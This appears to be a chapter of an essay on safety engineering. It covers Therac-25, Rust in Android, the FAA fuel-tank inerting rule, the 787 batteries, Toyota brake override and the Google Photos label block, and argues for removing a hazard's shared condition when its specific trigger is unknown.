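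In July 1985, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, repeatedly stopped during a radiation treatment and showed that it had delivered no dose. The operator was used to such interruptions and pressed the key to proceed each time. The patient received an overdose of 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

AECL couldn't reproduce the malfunction. It suspected one of the small switches that signaled the turntable's position to the computer, and redesigned the arrangement so that a single failed switch could no longer give the computer the wrong position. The company then told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, although it admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident".

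In the terms used above, AECL was claiming coverage of at least 0.99999. It could get that number only by leaving out the triggers it hadn't thought of. Leveson and Turner think the Hamilton overdose probably came from the software, in which case the repair didn't cover the cause.

The number also caused harm. In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn after treatment on a machine that AECL had modified that September. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed a malfunction was possible after such an improvement. They considered whether the patient's heating pad had caused the burn, and eventually recorded the cause as unknown.

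The next two accidents, at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, did lead to a diagnosis. In March 1986 the operator typed "x" for X-rays, realized she had meant "e" for electrons, and moved the cursor up to correct it. Three weeks later she made the same correction with another patient. Both men died from the overdoses. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until they could reproduce the fault, and found that it depended on how fast she typed. The software took about 8 seconds to set the machine's magnets. If the operator finished her correction within that time, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings.

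AECL first told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over its contacts, then prepared corrections to the code. The repair was sound and addressed a real cause, but in January 1987 the machine in Yakima gave another patient an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

The new fault was in a different part of the program, so correcting the Tyler fault would not have fixed it. While setting up a treatment, the software checked the turntable's position only if a counter was not zero. The program added one to the counter on every pass, but the counter could hold no number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment, with the turntable still in the mirror position.

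After that, the FDA changed its approach. In an internal memorandum of February 1987, it acknowledged that it could not possibly find every way the software might fail. It also mentioned two more features that might expose patients, including editing keys that could start the beam. The FDA asked AECL to tell hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine, and required a hardware interlock on the turntable.

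The final plan included a circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. Other devices blocked the beam when the turntable was in the mirror position or between positions. Ed Miller, an FDA official, later wrote that the agency couldn't be certain all the dangerous software problems had been found, but was confident that the new features would prevent catastrophic results.

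This meant acting without a complete diagnosis. Leveson and Turner conclude that there is no way to determine which particular software errors, if any, caused the first three accidents. The hardware still protects against a repeat of those accidents, provided they also involved a strong beam that nothing had spread out.

That proviso shows why engineers have to choose the condition carefully. A device that only checked that the turntable was in a permitted position might have caught the second Yakima accident, but it would have missed both accidents in Tyler, where the turntable was in a permitted position for the wrong beam. The condition these accidents shared was a mismatch between the beam and the equipment in its path. The circuit that measured each pulse detected something even closer to the harm, since it responded to excessive radiation however the mismatch had arisen.

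An independent consultant had recommended a separate check on the turntable in September 1985, before four of the six accidents. A Canadian regulator and the Hamilton clinic's lawyer asked for one too. AECL didn't install it. It's unclear how many overdoses the check would have prevented, because that depends on whether it would have compared the turntable's position with the beam.

The Therac-20 offers better evidence. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, looked for the same fault in his centre's Therac-20. Its fuses and breakers had been tripping since the centre acquired it, sometimes three times a week, mostly when a new class of students was learning to use it. Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings were triggering the same software error that had killed people in Texas. It had only been a nuisance in Chicago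 because the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

The Therac-20's software error had also remained undiagnosed. AECL's engineers reused Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25's software but left out the hardware that had made the older machine's errors harmless. A good barrier can hide the faults behind it, and those faults become dangerous when somebody removes the barrier or copies the design without it. If anyone had investigated the blown fuses earlier, AECL might have learned about the error before it built the new machine. This is a strong reason to record every time a barrier acts, even if nobody was hurt.

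The machine still produced a beam that could kill, so the interlocks weren't an example of inherently safe design. They depended on working sensors and circuits, and on being separate from the software. Leveson noted in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective three decades later, that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. Such a backup can fail together with the system it is supposed to protect.

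AECL also corrected the known errors and made 23 other changes to the software. The interlocks could stop overdoses but couldn't ensure that the machine delivered the right dose. Users had also complained of problems that gave patients 10% to 30% too little radiation, which is a different class of failure that blocking a dangerous beam doesn't prevent.

### Memory-safe languages

Programs keep their data in blocks of memory. In C and C++, a programming mistake can let code run past the end of a block (a *buffer overflow*) or keep using a block after releasing it (a *use-after-free*). An attacker who can cause one of these errors may be able to read secrets or take control of the program. According to ThreatDown, a security company's blog, such flaws are usually more severe than other vulnerabilities and more likely to attract attackers.

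*Memory-safety vulnerabilities* are security flaws that depend on a program accessing memory it shouldn't. They have many different triggers. A programmer might miscount, free a block of memory that another part of the program still needs, or trust a length from a malicious file. These mistakes lead to a memory-safety vulnerability only if the language allows the invalid access.

The programming language Rust prevents most invalid memory accesses. Its compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects code unless it can establish that every reference points to data that still exists. Some errors depend on values that aren't available until the program runs, such as a position in a list. For those, the compiler adds a check that stops the program before the invalid access occurs. Neither protection depends on why a programmer made a mistake or whether an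 attacker could exploit it.

Rust doesn't prevent every memory problem. ThreatDown's list of such problems includes memory leaks, where a program fails to release memory it no longer needs, and Rust permits leaks. They can exhaust a computer's memory, but they don't give a program access to the wrong data, so they don't depend on the condition that Rust removes.

#### What happened in Android

Google's Android operating system provides the best-known record of a large switch to Rust. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google reported in 2024 that memory-safety vulnerabilities had fallen from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, adds that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. Every year from 2019 to 2021, the share had been above 70%, which he gives as the industry norm. His 2025 figures leave out the last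 couple of months of the year, but he expects them to change little.

The drop in the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities is more convincing than the drop in their share, because a share can also fall when other vulnerabilities become more common. Neither drop shows how much of the improvement came from Rust, because Android also contains code in Java and Kotlin, which are memory-safe too, and Google introduced other protections over the same period.

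The density of vulnerabilities in each language's code is more direct evidence. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) reported that nobody had found a memory-safety vulnerability in Android's Rust code, while many of the C and C++ components had historically had more than one per thousand lines. Google didn't expect the number to stay at zero, and by late 2025 it had found one in about 5 million lines of Rust. Vander Stoep therefore estimates 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++.

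An estimate based on one error is uncertain. By the usual statistical method, a count of one is compatible with a true average of up to about 5.6, or 1.1 errors per million lines. Rust would still be about 900 times better at that density, so sampling error can't explain the difference.

A more serious concern is that the two numbers may not be comparable. The figure for C and C++ is historical, and researchers and attackers have had many years to search that code. Much of the Rust is new, so some of its vulnerabilities may not have been found yet, although Google uses Rust in security-sensitive components where people have good reason to look for them. The true ratio could be well below 1,000 and still be very large.

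Requiring memory safety also doesn't seem to have made Android's programmers less productive. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Google's own Android programmers, many of whom write both languages. The Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Programmers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. Google didn't assign tasks to languages at random, so some of the gap may reflect the kind of work that teams chose to do in Rust.

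#### Unsafe code

Google can't apply the rule everywhere. An operating system has to communicate with hardware and with code in other languages, and the compiler can't check everything this involves. Rust lets programmers mark blocks of such code as `unsafe`, which permits a few operations the compiler would otherwise forbid. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in `unsafe` blocks.

If unsafe Rust were as error-prone as C, which has 1,000 vulnerabilities per million lines, the 200,000 unsafe lines (4% of 5 million) should contain about 200 vulnerabilities. Google has found one in all of its Rust. The rule cut exposure by 96%, which alone would make the code 25 times safer, but the measured improvement is more than 1,000 times.

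So the error rate depends on the condition, and here that helps. Vander Stoep suggests this is because most of Rust's checks still apply inside an unsafe block, programmers can wrap the block so they only have to reason about a small piece of code, and reviewers look at it with extra suspicion. A rule that leaves a small, clearly marked remainder lets people concentrate their attention there. The storeroom's owner doesn't get this benefit if the remaining solvent is where the power tools are.

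The one error was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image library. Google found it before it reached a public release. Android's memory allocator, the component that assigns blocks of memory, had placed inaccessible pages around the relevant blocks, so the overflow would have caused a crash instead of giving an attacker control. Those pages also helped Google find the error, but the crash reports didn't clearly identify it as an overflow, which slowed the investigation. Google has since corrected the reports.

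An attacker may need only one exploitable flaw, however many others Rust has prevented. Vander Stoep replies that attackers often have to chain several flaws together to get past a system's defences, which is harder when flaws are scarce. This is a good reason to reduce the density of flaws, but it also explains why Google kept the other defences.

#### Old code

Rust does not make the C and C++ already in a phone any safer. Google has concentrated on new and actively developed code, and in 2025 its own programmers were still adding more C++ than they removed, though at a falling rate. The amount of this C++ has therefore grown, while the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities has fallen by more than three quarters.

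Vulnerabilities could fall even though the shared condition is now more common, if programmers introduce most of them in new code and old code gradually becomes safer as people find and correct its errors. Writing new components in Rust would then prevent new errors while ordinary debugging removes the old ones. Google's figures fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because they don't separate vulnerabilities in old code from those in new code.

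The choice between the two methods depends on the age of the code. In new code, a compiler can reject dangerous operations with little extra effort. For millions of lines that already exist, Google must either rewrite them, which takes years and may introduce other kinds of errors, or keep looking for the faults one at a time.

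## Justifying a rule when the trigger is unconfirmed

Aviation regulators faced a similar choice between finding faults one at a time and removing a condition that all of them required. On 17 July 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people aboard. In 2001 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told manufacturers to search for anything that could ignite the vapour in a fuel tank. In 2008 it told them to make the vapour harder to ignite. The FAA issued the 2008 rule although nobody had confirmed what ignited the vapour on Flight 800, and although its central estimate was that the rule would cost $355 million more than its benefits were worth.

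### What the investigators established

The explosion happened in the centre wing tank, whose fuel capacity the flight to Paris didn't need. The tank could hold about 12,900 gallons and contained roughly 50. Air-conditioning units underneath it had been running for about two and a half hours in hot weather. According to the FAA's *Trans World Airways Flight 800, N93119*, the space above the fuel reached 145 °F (63 °C) in a later flight that reproduced these conditions. The heat evaporated some of the fuel, and the vapour formed a flammable mixture with the air in the tank.

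The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't make rules, was sure that this mixture had exploded and broken up the aircraft. Its *Aircraft Accident Report* (2000) rejected a bomb or missile as the cause and judged it very unlikely that lightning, static electricity, a faulty pump or any of several other sources had ignited the vapour. The most likely source was a short circuit outside the tank, which could have put excess voltage on the fuel gauge wires. But the NTSB could not determine where in the tank the vapour had ignited, or how the electrical energy had turned into a spark.

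At that temperature and altitude, the vapour in the tank needed very little energy to ignite, so investigators couldn't rule out a source just because it was weak. A severe hazard can have more possible triggers than a mild one, which makes the specific cause harder to find and removing the hazard more valuable.

For decades, designers had assumed that the vapour in a fuel tank was always flammable and had tried to keep out everything that could ignite it. The assumption was a cautious one for judging whether a spark would be dangerous, but it gave them little reason to find out how often the vapour was actually flammable, or to avoid putting hot machinery under the tank.

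Airlines did not regularly inspect the probes of the 747's fuel gauge, because the probes normally ran on a few volts and had withstood several thousand in tests. Investigators later found that sulphide deposits could build up on such probes without affecting the gauge, and could produce an arc if a higher voltage reached them. The *Aircraft Accident Report* called a philosophy of relying only on eliminating ignition sources "fundamentally flawed", and warned against using fault trees as the only proof that a tank was safe.

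### The search for ignition sources

The FAA nevertheless began with ignition sources. Special Federal Aviation Regulation 88 (SFAR 88), part of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review* (2001), required manufacturers to show that nothing in their existing tanks could ignite the vapour, and to write maintenance instructions to keep it that way. The same rule addressed the shared condition, flammable vapour, only in new types of aircraft. Their designers had to either minimise the vapour or prevent catastrophic damage if it ignited.

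The Fuel Tank Harmonization Working Group's *Final Report* predicted that the planned ignition measures would reduce the danger as much as limiting a tank's flammability to 6% of the time. The FAA later estimated that a centre tank with heat sources nearby was flammable 12% to 24% of the time, depending on the aircraft and how an airline used it. For such tanks, the prediction amounts to preventing between half and three-quarters of explosions. The working group put the cost at $1 billion to $2 billion.

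The manufacturers carried out their reviews, and new ignition sources kept appearing. The FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) describes several that the reviews had missed:

- Lightning could cause sparks at the fuel-gauge probes of the Airbus A320.
- A badly fitted screw in an A320 fuel pump could fall into the windings, cause a spark and leave a hole through which burning vapour could reach the tank.
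- A Boeing 777 flew for more than 30 days with an open hole between its centre tank and the wheel well, where the brakes routinely get hot enough to ignite fuel vapour.
- A wing tank on a Boeing 727 exploded on the ground at Bangalore in 2006. Mechanics had fitted Teflon sleeves to protect the pump wires, but the modification wore out early and failed to prevent a spark.

A new pump designed to meet the strictest requirements of SFAR 88 also produced an ignition source during a test. In April 2008 the FAA learned that mechanics had carried out another ordered repair incorrectly, so some aircraft were flying without the intended protection.

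The FAA concluded that it was "unlikely to identify and eradicate all possible sources of ignition". The incidents support this, but they do not show what share of the danger remained. A long list of newly discovered sources could mean that the search had missed most of the danger, or that people were now reporting rare faults they would once have ignored.

Meanwhile, the evidence about the shared condition grew stronger. Centre tanks had also exploded on a Philippine Airlines Boeing 737 in 1990 and a Thai Airways 737 in 2001, and investigators didn't identify the ignition source in either case. Both aircraft were on the ground in hot weather with nearly empty centre tanks. The FAA added a fourth case, a Boeing 727 destroyed after a bomb exploded on board over Colombia in 1989. According to the NTSB, the bomb punctured the centre tank and ignited the vapour but did not fatally damage the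 structure. Airlines objected that the new rule would not have saved that aircraft, and the FAA left terrorism out of its estimate of the benefits.

### Making the vapour harder to ignite

Air is about 21% oxygen. Pumping enough nitrogen into the space above the fuel lowers the oxygen level until the vapour cannot burn. Engineers call this *inerting*. Military aircraft already used it, but in the late 1990s an advisory committee judged the military systems too heavy, complicated, unreliable and expensive for airlines.

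Military inerting systems kept oxygen in fuel tanks at 9% or less because they had to protect against enemy fire. FAA tests showed that 12% was low enough to keep the kinds of spark that a fault or lightning might cause in an airliner from igniting fuel vapor. A system designed for 12% needed less nitrogen and could be smaller and simpler. By 2006 the FAA had approved inerting systems for versions of the Boeing 747 and 737.

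Some commenters doubted the 12% figure, noting that the French chemical industry aimed for 5% in large containers. The FAA replied that 12% had prevented ignition even in Navy tests with incendiary ammunition, which releases far more energy than a wiring fault.

Instead of using nitrogen, manufacturers could meet the 2008 rule by cooling the fuel, pressurising the tank, or filling it with foam that keeps a fire from becoming an explosion. If a centre tank's vapour was flammable more than 7% of the time, manufacturers who chose to reduce flammability had to bring the average down to 3%. That average covered time on the ground and in the air, including periods when the flammability-reduction system was broken. No more than 1.8 percentage points could come from those periods, and no more than 1.8 from periods when the system was running but the vapour could still burn.

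A separate 3% limit applied on the ground and during takeoff and climb on days above 80 °F (27 °C). Without this limit, a manufacturer could have met the average by making the tank very safe at high altitude while leaving it flammable on a hot runway. The rule covered new aircraft and about 2,700 existing airliners, which could not carry passengers after 2017 without the equipment.

### Counting explosions

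The FAA started with three explosions of heated centre tanks in about 430 million flight hours, or about one per 140 million, the figure most airlines preferred. But the total included years when the first repairs after Flight 800 were already reducing the danger, so the FAA adopted Boeing's estimate of one per 100 million. Its original proposal had used one per 60 million.

Three accidents are too few to distinguish between these figures. A count of three is compatible with a true average of about 0.6 to 8.8, by the method used earlier for Android's single Rust error. Over 430 million hours, that means a rate between one explosion per 700 million hours and one per 50 million.

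Affected aircraft would fly about 370 million hours from 2008 to 2042. At the FAA's rate, 3.7 of them would explode if nobody did anything more. The FAA assumed that SFAR 88 would prevent half of these explosions. Since airlines needed time to install the new equipment, passenger aircraft fitted with it would fly 303 million of the hours. The expected number of passenger aircraft saved was therefore

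$$\frac{303}{100} \times 0.5 \approx 1.52$$

New cargo aircraft brought the expected number of explosions prevented to 1.56. If explosions occur independently at this rate, the rule would have about a 79% chance of preventing at least one.

For this calculation, the FAA had to estimate both the exposure and coverage terms defined earlier. The FAA assumed that equipment meeting the 3% limit would prevent 95% of the explosions that remained after the search for ignition sources. Airbus and the Association of European Airlines objected that 95% implied a twentyfold reduction in flammability, while meeting the 3% limit would reduce it only three- to fivefold.

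The FAA replied that the 95% was a judgement about how well the equipment would work in practice, not a calculation comparing flammability before and after the rule. The approved systems performed better than the limit required, and the vapour was rarely flammable while they were running. The improvement was greatest in hot weather, when the earlier accidents had happened. Without the equipment, the vapour in a heated tank was flammable for about half of a climb on a hot day, and the FAA expected the rule to reduce this to less than 0.5%.

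It is reasonable to give most weight to the conditions in which accidents occur, but doing so does not measure effectiveness at 95%. The published count of 1.56 prevented explosions seems to be based on 100% effectiveness, since it equals the number expected on the equipped aircraft without the equipment. An effectiveness of 95% would prevent about 1.48, and the industry's three- to fivefold reduction would prevent between 1.0 and 1.2.

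The coverage of SFAR 88 mattered much more. The Air Transport Association, which represented American airlines, expected it to prevent 90% of explosions, and Airbus suggested 75% to 90%. At 90%, the new equipment would save only about 0.3 passenger aircraft instead of 1.5. Airbus also argued that the ignition measures had already reduced the rate to one explosion per billion flight hours, the usual target for a catastrophic failure. That rate follows from a starting rate of one per 100 million and 90% coverage. At 50% coverage, the rate would still be five times the target.

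The FAA noted that the airlines had submitted no data to support 90%, and that Sandia National Laboratories considered 50% reasonable and 75% too optimistic. It also reported that its simulations could not statistically reject 50%, but this is a weak argument because, with data on so few accidents, many other figures can't be rejected either. The newly discovered ignition sources were better evidence against 90%, although they couldn't establish that the right figure was 50% rather than 70%.

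### A rule that lost money on average

The FAA valued each prevented death at $5.5 million. It expected an average explosion in flight to kill 142 people and one on the ground to kill 14, and assumed that 80% of explosions would happen in flight. After adding the costs of the aircraft, the investigation and people being afraid to fly, it estimated the average loss per explosion at about $1 billion.

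Many of the explosions would happen decades later, and the FAA discounted future benefits by 7% a year. The rule's expected benefits were therefore $657 million, against costs of $1,012 million. At that value per accident, the rule would have to prevent about 2.3 explosions to pay for itself. The FAA expected only about 1.85 after SFAR 88, so even installing the equipment on every aircraft immediately would not have been enough.

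The FAA repeated the calculation with different assumptions. The table gives benefits minus costs in millions of dollars.

| Share of explosions SFAR 88 prevents | Value of a prevented death | Net benefit, future discounted 7% a year | Net benefit, future discounted 3% a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | $3 million | −308 | −246 |
| 25% | $5.5 million | −23 | +149 |
| 25% | $8 million | +230 | +642 |
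| 50% | $3 million | −543 | −667 |
| 50% | $5.5 million | −355 | −368 |
| 50% | $8 million | −184 | −75 |
| 75% | $3 million | −777 | −1,088 |
| 75% | $5.5 million | −682 | −992 |
| 75% | $8 million | −598 | −792 |

The rule's benefits exceed its costs in only three of the 18 cases. All three assume that the search for ignition sources would prevent just a quarter of explosions, and they use either the highest value for a life or a lower discount rate with at least the middle value. In its central case, the FAA could not justify the rule on expected costs and benefits.

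The FAA argued instead that an average is a poor guide to rare disasters. If the equipment prevented one in-flight explosion by 2012 on an aircraft with 190 people aboard, the benefits would exceed the costs. The FAA puts the chance that benefits would exceed costs at 26% in one passage and 23% in another, without explaining the difference. Both figures are far below the 79% chance of preventing at least one explosion, because preventing an accident in the 2030s would count for much less than preventing one in 2012.

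A one-in-four chance of coming out ahead is a weak argument by itself. A lottery ticket can also come out ahead, and the average already includes the good outcomes.

### Why the FAA went ahead

American agencies must determine that a rule's benefits justify its costs, and the FAA declared that its fuel tank rule met this test. The agency wanted to "eliminate the substantial probability of a high consequence fuel tank explosion accident". It had found ignition sources that the reviews had missed, and a practical remedy now existed. It also thought that an explosion would cause more disruption than in its main estimate if people mistook it for terrorism, but considered this too speculative to include.

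The FAA had already counted the deaths when it estimated the rule's benefits, so the size of a disaster can't justify the rule on its own. To count severity again, the FAA would have had to argue that one accident killing 142 people is worse than 142 accidents killing one person each, which it did not do explicitly.

Hansson's argument for the lifeboats supports the FAA better. The estimate depended on how many ignition sources engineers would fail to find, and nobody could check that number. Since passengers would die if it was too optimistic, a regulator might reasonably choose a more pessimistic number and risk wasting airlines' money. But like Hansson's argument, this reasoning sets no limit on how much to spend.

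The FAA did not require owners to modify existing cargo aircraft. It estimated that preventing one death on those aircraft would cost about $31 billion, compared with $11 million on existing passenger aircraft and $8 million on new ones. The cargo figure is so high because few people fly on these aircraft and because the FAA heavily discounted deaths it projected about 50 years in the future. The NTSB and pilots' unions objected that cargo aircraft also fly over cities. The FAA also exempted private operators, reasoning that they could choose to accept the risk themselves.

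Airbus, several airlines and the European regulator called the rule premature and asked for more research. Others wanted the FAA to correct only the Boeing 737 and 747, the models that had exploded. The FAA replied that Airbus aircraft also had air-conditioning equipment under the centre tank, ran low-voltage gauge wires beside high-power ones, and used fuel pumps from the same suppliers. This disagreement was about how broadly to define the class of failure. Correcting only the Boeing models made sense if the problem was an ageing Boeing design, but not if it was flammable vapour in a heated tank, regardless of manufacturer.

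The FAA thought further research would not change its conclusion. It was probably right about the need to reduce flammability, since no plausible study would have shown that every ignition source could be found. But a better estimate of coverage could have changed the conclusion about whether to modify old aircraft, as the table shows.

### New hazards and lost protections

Several commenters warned that nitrogen could suffocate maintenance workers who climb inside fuel tanks. An industry working group had predicted that inerting would suffocate between 24 and 81 people from 2005 to 2020. By the FAA's averages, preventing 1.52 explosions would save about 177 lives over a longer period. If the group was right, these deaths would have offset a substantial part of the benefit.

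The FAA pointed out that the prediction of deaths from suffocation came from accidents in all kinds of workplaces, including a nursing home where someone connected nitrogen to the oxygen supply. Workers entering fuel tanks already had to ventilate them, measure the oxygen and wear respirators. The FAA added a requirement for warning signs but counted no suffocation deaths, reasoning that any such death would result from breaking existing safety rules.

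The objection to the data was fair, but the second argument was inconsistent. The FAA argued against relying on SFAR 88 because mechanics make mistakes even with correct instructions, so it could not then assume that workers would always follow the instructions for entering a tank. A small number of deaths would have been a more reasonable estimate than zero.

Canada's regulator worried that the equipment itself might create ignition sources or heat the tank. The FAA acknowledged that any new system could cause harm, but expected existing design standards and new reliability requirements to control the danger.

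The FAA also decided that aircraft complying with the flammability rule would no longer need devices to stop excess voltage from entering the tanks through the wiring. SFAR 88 reviews had shown that most aircraft with highly flammable tanks needed these devices, and the NTSB considered that route the most likely one on Flight 800. Canada's regulator had argued that both protections were necessary.

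So the rule replaced some of the work on ignition, even though the FAA described it as an additional layer. That left less protection if the inerting system failed. The approved systems had no backup, and airlines could fly for a limited time with them switched off. The FAA accepted this because measures against ignition would still be in place, although it had just dropped one of them.

### Europe's decision and the later record

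The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) agreed with the FAA about new aircraft but not about those already in service. It recommended inerting or similar equipment on newly built airliners from January 2012, and manufacturers complied. It then considered requiring airlines to modify existing aircraft. According to EASA's *Explanatory Note to Decision 2014/024/R* (2014), modifying them would prevent 0.22 accidents and 37 deaths by 2036 at a cost of €662 million, or €17.9 million per death prevented. EASA decided against the requirement, as its studies in 2004 and 2008 had recommended.

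The FAA and its European counterpart both wanted to reduce flammability and had the same accidents to learn from. The European aircraft without the equipment would gradually retire anyway, so the benefit of modifying them shrank every year. The European decision is therefore not evidence that the FAA had chosen the wrong condition. Google faced a similar choice between writing new code in Rust and rewriting old code.

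The accident record can't settle the disagreement. The last of the three explosions in the FAA's estimate happened in 2001, four years before the agency approved the first of the new inerting systems, so the period without explosions began before the systems were in use. If SFAR 88 alone had reduced explosions to one per 200 million flight hours and the new equipment did nothing, airlines would still have a 37% chance of flying another 200 million hours without an explosion.

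Flammability is easier to check. Engineers can measure oxygen in a tank and record how often the system breaks down. The FAA required manufacturers to report on the system's reliability twice a year for up to five years.

### The Boeing 787 batteries

In January 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Boeing 787 parked at Boston, and nine days later another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after one of its batteries overheated. In the fuel-tank case, the FAA could leave aircraft flying while it considered what to do, but now it had to decide whether a whole fleet could fly. Regulators grounded the 787 worldwide.

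Boeing had predicted that such a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but the second battery failed before the fleet had flown 100,000. The prediction resembled AECL's calculation for the Therac-25, which gave a precise probability but left out the kind of fault that caused the accidents.

Each battery had eight cells, and one overheating cell could heat its neighbours until they failed too, a process called *thermal runaway*. Investigators suspected a short circuit inside a cell but couldn't establish what had caused it. Boeing's engineers considered about 80 possible causes and decided to protect the aircraft against all of them. They put more insulation between the cells, changed the charging limits, and enclosed the battery in a steel box with a pipe that carries smoke outside.

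The FAA approved the changes in April 2013, and the 787s returned to service soon afterwards. The charging limits were meant to make failures less likely, and the box was meant to keep a failed battery from harming the aircraft, whatever had started the failure. Neither removed the flammable material from the battery. Airbus came closer to eliminating the hazard that year when it decided to introduce its A350 with nickel-cadmium batteries, which were heavier, instead of lithium-ion ones.

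The official reports appeared in 2014, more than a year after the 787 returned to service. The NTSB attributed the Boston fire to an internal short circuit in one cell that spread to the others. It could not establish why the short circuit happened, though it found weaknesses in how the cells were made. It also criticised Boeing for failing to design for the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing this when it certified the aircraft. Japan's investigators reached a similar conclusion about the second battery. They thought low temperatures might have contributed, but could not identify the mechanism.

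In January 2014, before either report came out, one cell in the redesigned battery of a parked 787 in Tokyo overheated and released smoke, but the other seven did not overheat. The steel box and the insulation seem to have worked as intended. The event also confirmed that the redesign had not removed every cause of cell failure, so the battery still needed protection against a failure spreading from one cell to the others.

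One incident isn't enough to establish how reliable the box is. But two national investigations ended without finding a root cause, so waiting for one could have kept the aircraft grounded indefinitely.

### Toyota and brake override

Toyota's problem was harder because investigators often couldn't reproduce the failures drivers reported, and the suspected cause was software. Complaints that its cars accelerated by themselves had been growing for years when, in August 2009, a floor mat trapped the accelerator pedal of a Lexus near San Diego and the car sped out of control, killing four people. Toyota recalled millions of cars to correct floor mats and pedals that could stick, but many people suspected a fault in the electronic throttle.

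The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, asked NASA to investigate. NASA's engineers examined the electronics and more than 280,000 lines of code. In 2011 they reported finding no electronic fault that could cause the large throttle openings in the reported accidents, but cautioned that this did not prove such a fault couldn't occur. NHTSA concluded that pedal entrapment and sticking pedals were the known defects, and that many other drivers had probably pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake.

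The question was still unsettled in 2013, when an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash after a software expert testified that a failure in part of the program could leave the throttle open. Toyota disputed that its software was at fault. The verdict doesn't show that the fault caused other accidents, but the dispute shows how long people can argue about a software diagnosis.

Toyota had meanwhile begun adding *brake override*, which reduces engine power if the driver presses the brake while the throttle is open. It is meant to work whether a floor mat, a sticky pedal or an electronic fault is holding the throttle open, because in all three cases the harm requires the engine to keep powering the car while the driver is trying to stop.

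A brake override doesn't engage when a driver presses the accelerator by mistake, because the driver isn't pressing the brake. This probably leaves out a large share of the accidents. Also, if the override runs in the same software as the throttle control, one fault might disable both. Leveson identified this weakness in backups that depend on the system they are supposed to protect.

In 2012 NHTSA proposed requiring brake override on all new light vehicles, but it eventually withdrew the proposal because manufacturers were already installing the feature voluntarily. As a result, no federal standard requires manufacturers to keep the feature or specifies how well it must work.

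### Grounds for acting without a confirmed cause

All these decisions needed a known shared condition. Regulators knew from chemistry that fuel vapour needs oxygen to burn, whatever the spark. A battery fire has to spread from the failed cell to cause the kind of damage seen in Boston, and an open throttle is most dangerous when the brakes can't overcome the engine. Regulators could rely on these conditions while the trigger was still in doubt because nobody had to infer them from a handful of accidents. Developers of learned systems will often have to work harder to find a condition they can trust this much.

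If earlier investigations missed causes, that is a reason not to wait for a complete diagnosis. The FAA had the strongest evidence of this, because new ignition sources appeared after manufacturers had completed the searches required by law. At Boeing, two battery failures had already discredited the company's estimate that such failures were extremely rare. The evidence was weaker in Toyota's case because NASA had looked for an electronic cause and found none. The argument for brake override therefore relied more on the mechanical causes that investigators had confirmed, with protection against an undiscovered fault as an additional benefit.

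Severity explains why regulators were willing to act on uncertain estimates, but not what they decided. EASA knew that a fuel-tank explosion could kill everyone on board and still declined to require modifications to old aircraft. It decided differently from the FAA mainly because of the expected number of accidents and the cost of preventing them.

The remaining ground for a rule is that the fix is *affordable*. Inerting fuel tanks would have prevented explosions in the 1990s too, but the industry rejected it until tests showed that a smaller system would be enough. Carmakers adopted brake override without a legal requirement because it added little to the cost of cars with electronic throttles. Fitting inerting systems to existing airliners still cost enough that two regulators with the same evidence reached opposite decisions.

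## Bounding a learned component's outputs and actions

Chemists understand the conditions for a fuel-tank fire better than anyone understands the inside of a trained network. But a developer can always see the network's outputs, so the simplest design rule for a learned system is to forbid one of them without changing the model.

### Deleting a label

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label, which Android Authority then called at least a temporary solution.

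Google Photos' block on gorilla searches lasted for years. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test on 40,000 images, including many of animals. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it was blocking all four words. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reports a similar test on 44 images. The app found cats and kangaroos, but no gorillas, chimpanzees, monkeys, baboons or orangutans. Searches for baboons and orangutans had worked in 2018, so Google seems to have extended the block. Google now also uses its Gemini models for complex searches, according to its *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*, so the 2023 results may not describe the current app.

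The app can't call a person a gorilla without displaying the word, so blocking the word prevents every such mistake, whether it comes from bad lighting, an odd camera angle or an unbalanced training set. Anyone can check the block by running a search.

Google also had a plausible diagnosis. Two former employees told The New York Times that the training images included too few Black people, and that too few employees had tried the app before its release. Google says it has since diversified its image data. But better data makes an error rarer, not impossible. Google Photos had 500 million users by 2018, so an error that affected one user in ten million would still have affected 50 people.

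Removing the label made photos of apes harder to find. When WIRED uploaded 20 pictures of chimpanzees and gorillas to Google Photos, some turned up in searches for "forest", "jungle" or "zoo", and the rest were hard to find. This is a small loss for a photo album. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label "at least for a while". Removing it wouldn't work for a conservation group that counts gorillas with automatic cameras.

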